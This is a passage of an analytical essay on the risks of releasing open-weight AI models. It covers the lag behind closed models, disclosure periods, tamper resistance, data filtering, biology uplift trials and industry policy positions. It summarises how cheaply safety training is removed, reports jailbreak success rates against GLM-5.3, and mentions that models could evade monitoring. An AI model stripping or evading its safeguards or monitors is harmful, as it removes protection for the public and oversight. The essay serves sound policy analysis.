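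Alexander also expects criminals to use open models for hacking, but he would not ban the models in advance. He argues that societies usually act only after some harm, and that governments would respond to damaging hacks long before the internet collapsed. A ban then could stop new releases, but it would not remove the copies people already had.

### The lag between open and closed models

Open models trail the best closed ones, and some people argue that this delay makes open release safer. Alexander estimated the delay at about six months. If open models became dangerous while closed ones remained under control, he argued, people could use the closed models during those months to study the danger and prepare for it. In cybersecurity, defenders could use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers had similarly capable open models.

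In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are a better measure of the models' relative skill than of their chances against a well-protected company.

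The latest measurement, from 3 December 2026, uses a general index of ability. Raschka measured each open model's lag as the number of days between the public release of its weights and that of the first closed model with at least the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo was 175 days behind at its release.

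A model can be further behind in a particular skill than on a general index. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but it scored only 32.2% when British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). As Raschka pointed out, laboratories may also have private models that are further ahead. These help other defenders only if the laboratories share them.

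The lag between closed and open models protects people only if defenders use it to find flaws and users install the fixes. Two months may be plenty for a browser company but far too little for a hospital that updates some equipment once a year. The argument from the lag also conflicts with the argument for balancing power, because defenders have less time to prepare as open models get closer to closed ones. Guillaume Verdon wants open models close behind closed ones so that nobody can dominate, and Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world.

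A disclosure period would set aside that time deliberately. After finishing a model, a developer would let defenders use it through a controlled service for an agreed number of weeks or months before publishing the weights. Security researchers already do something similar when they report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it before they announce it. The release of Kimi K3 included a short, informal version of this. The two governments published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before the date Moonshot had announced for the weights.

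Zuckerberg proposed giving governments unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers could start repairing critical systems before release. He opposed long delays because he thought even a month could lose the United States its lead, but he accepted that the government might need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". His plan would delay developers less than a disclosure period would, but it would leave most private companies without early access unless the government passed on what it learned.

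No single country can impose a disclosure period on every developer, and a period that suits large software companies may be too short for everyone else. A disclosure period also helps only against dangers that defenders can fix before it ends. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

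## Irreversible release, removable safeguards and biological misuse

### What a developer gives up

A disclosure period can delay the release of a model's weights, but the release can't be undone. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 because it had kept the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and urged everyone to switch, but it could not have removed the copies people already had.

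The developer of a closed model can also repair it for every customer at once, check customers' identities, look for patterns of misuse, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. A developer can do none of this with copies that other people run. A site such as Hugging Face can stop offering a dangerous model, which makes it harder to find, but people can still pass on their copies. Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

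A dangerous model may also look safe when it is released. Casper and colleagues point out that a little further training, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above those its developer advertised. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to predict what people might get the model to do years later, while the developer of a closed model can wait and see.

### Why safeguards do not bind someone who has the weights

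Developers protect closed models partly with filters, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can leave the filters out. Safety fine-tuning is built into the weights, so it comes with every copy, but it mostly changes how the model responds to harmful requests and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to respond differently.

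Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a far more capable model that Z.ai released in 2026. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but one skilled team can publish an altered version for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have made thousands of text models with disabled safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic sexual images of children.

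Attackers may not even need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The comparison also favours closed models by design, because Anthropic can surround Claude with filters that a downloaded model need not have, but a developer does give up that advantage when it publishes the weights.

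### How far tamper resistance has come

Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters, so researchers have tried to build protection into the weights themselves. They measure tamper resistance, which is how much further training the protection withstands before it fails, usually in training steps. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples.

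One approach is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. Inventors of unlearning methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked these methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps, and many failed within dozens. The knowledge often seems to remain in the model but become harder to reach.

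Filtering the training data works better, because further training cannot bring back knowledge the model never had. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others removed text about biological threats before training a model. The model then withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning and was more than ten times as resistant as models protected after training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge, without reducing its useful abilities.

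Filtering training data has limits. O'Brien's model could still answer dangerous questions when someone supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. Filtering had little effect when it was tried for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker's main obstacle may then be finding suitable training material, and nobody knows how hard that is.

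Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the exercises in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding material. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but it still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3.

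Hacking is hard to filter out because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Experiments so far suggest that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science, but this makes the model less useful to honest people in that field, such as vaccine researchers.

AE Studio, a technology company, has worked with Anthropic on a way around this. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate module, a small group of extra weights, for each of four sensitive fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. When they trained the model on virology texts, they updated mainly the virology module and sometimes froze the general weights so that only the module learned from the texts. Deleting the module afterwards left a model that performed much like one never trained on those texts. A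 developer could in principle publish the weights without the module and let vetted laboratories use the complete model.

The reduced model resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, while a model that had unlearned the same material recovered nearly all of it. But the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn a modular model into an assistant that follows instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

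### How much AI helps with biology

These protections matter most if models give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff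 who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although chance could plausibly explain the difference. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

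The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because so few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete them, and at the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder, but trained biologists might benefit more than beginners because they can ask better questions and notice a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

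Developers have since judged newer models against their own thresholds. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

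Testers of an open model also need to know what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it for harm. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. For the test, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It concluded that the altered model still did worse than its closed model o3 and added little to the biological abilities of existing open models. Open models have improved greatly since that test in August 2025. Anthropic's more recent tests of GLM-5.3 measured hacking, not biological abilities.

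### Anthropic's position

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in July 2026, after the company had declined to sign the open letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing anything. His second concern was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could increase this second risk, but that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

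Amodei instead wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop companies from copying rivals' models through large-scale training on their output. He also wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Developers of weaker models, such as start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The testing would have to include China, which he thought possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI.

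Amodei disagreed with the letter's signatories about defence. He worried that capable models might let an attacker use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He did not claim to know this, and wanted tests to settle it.

Under the same test, a closed model with a dangerous ability might pass because filters and account checks contain the danger, while an open model with the same ability would fail. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. Mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on the strongest open models, which would help Anthropic commercially. That commercial interest is a good reason to have someone independent run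 the tests and set the pass mark, but it doesn't make the danger less real.

### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of open models reply that only marginal risk counts, so a release that adds nothing to what people can already do is harmless. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended watching for changes.

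It is hard to decide what to compare a release with. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, each looks nearly harmless, but together they multiply the likelihood by 2.6. Moonshot could point out that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on its hacking test, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 81.0%, set no new record. DeepSeek could make the same argument about the next model. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any capable open model existed, would show the total increase. A closed model is a poor baseline because, if its developer blocks dangerous requests, it does not offer everyone the same help as a downloadable one.

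Another reply is that closed models are not safe either, since spies can steal them and users can jailbreak them or alter them through fine-tuning services. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough, but a closed developer can also inspect the material that customers submit, close their accounts and withdraw the service. A thief who steals the weights escapes these controls, but theft initially gives the model to one group, while publication gives it to everyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

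Gomes also argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would drive users to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored copies. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade controls on chips and office software, but not how many would-be terrorists would find a substitute for an unpublished model. Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips. These checks would work even on modified models, but older chips lack them.

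Some hope to control physical materials instead, because knowledge spreads more easily than laboratory supplies. The trial with novices also suggests that practical skill remains a barrier. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. This screening works whichever model the customer used, so it is worth having whether or not developers publish their models. However, it fails if an attacker can find one supplier that does not screen, and it would do little in the case Amodei fears, where widely available materials are enough.

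Alexander would wait for early warnings. He notes that the median non-state biological attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects a small AI-assisted attack to come first and governments to panic and ban everything. He acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that such attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that the warning might never come.

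This objection is serious because the chance of a warning could be low. If attempted attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). If there is one attempt every five years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of a warning in that year is only 18%. Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, but even if it tripled them, the chance would rise only to 45%. The median is also a poor measure of the danger, because the concern is a single attack far worse than the rest.

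Damaging hacks might provide the warning instead, and governments already show signs of alarm. Baptista reported that China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. But a ban would come too late for models already published, and Özcan and colleagues warned that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake". Alexander's approach is reasonable for hacking, where most of the damage is repairable, but it is a much greater gamble for a pandemic.

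### What an open-weight developer concedes

Some open-weight developers now accept much of the case against unrestricted release. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of the most capable open models. The framework acknowledges that a release is irreversible, that others can remove the safeguards, and that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. It recommends that developers judge an open model by what a skilled and well-funded team could get out of it, and treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

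Under the guide, developers would sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe enough to publish even if someone removes its safeguards. Developers would restrict access to a yellow-zone model or widen it in stages, for example by starting with vetted researchers, and they would suspend the release of a red-zone model. These concessions matter because Z.ai's business includes publishing weights, but the guide is voluntary. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of a staged release because Z.ai let vetted security partners test it before publishing the weights. Anthropic's tests of the same model suggest that a staged release does little good if the safeguards are still weak when the weights are published.

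Tse and colleagues do not include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, in their list of risks that open release makes worse. They found "no substantial evidence" that open release worsens it, and would add it if such evidence appeared. This is a reasonable reading, because closed developers have the most capable models and nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably. But they also warn that a flaw in a widely used open model, including an ability to evade monitoring, can spread to everything built on it. If a model's dangerous tendencies were discovered only after release, a closed developer could shut down its service, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open model.
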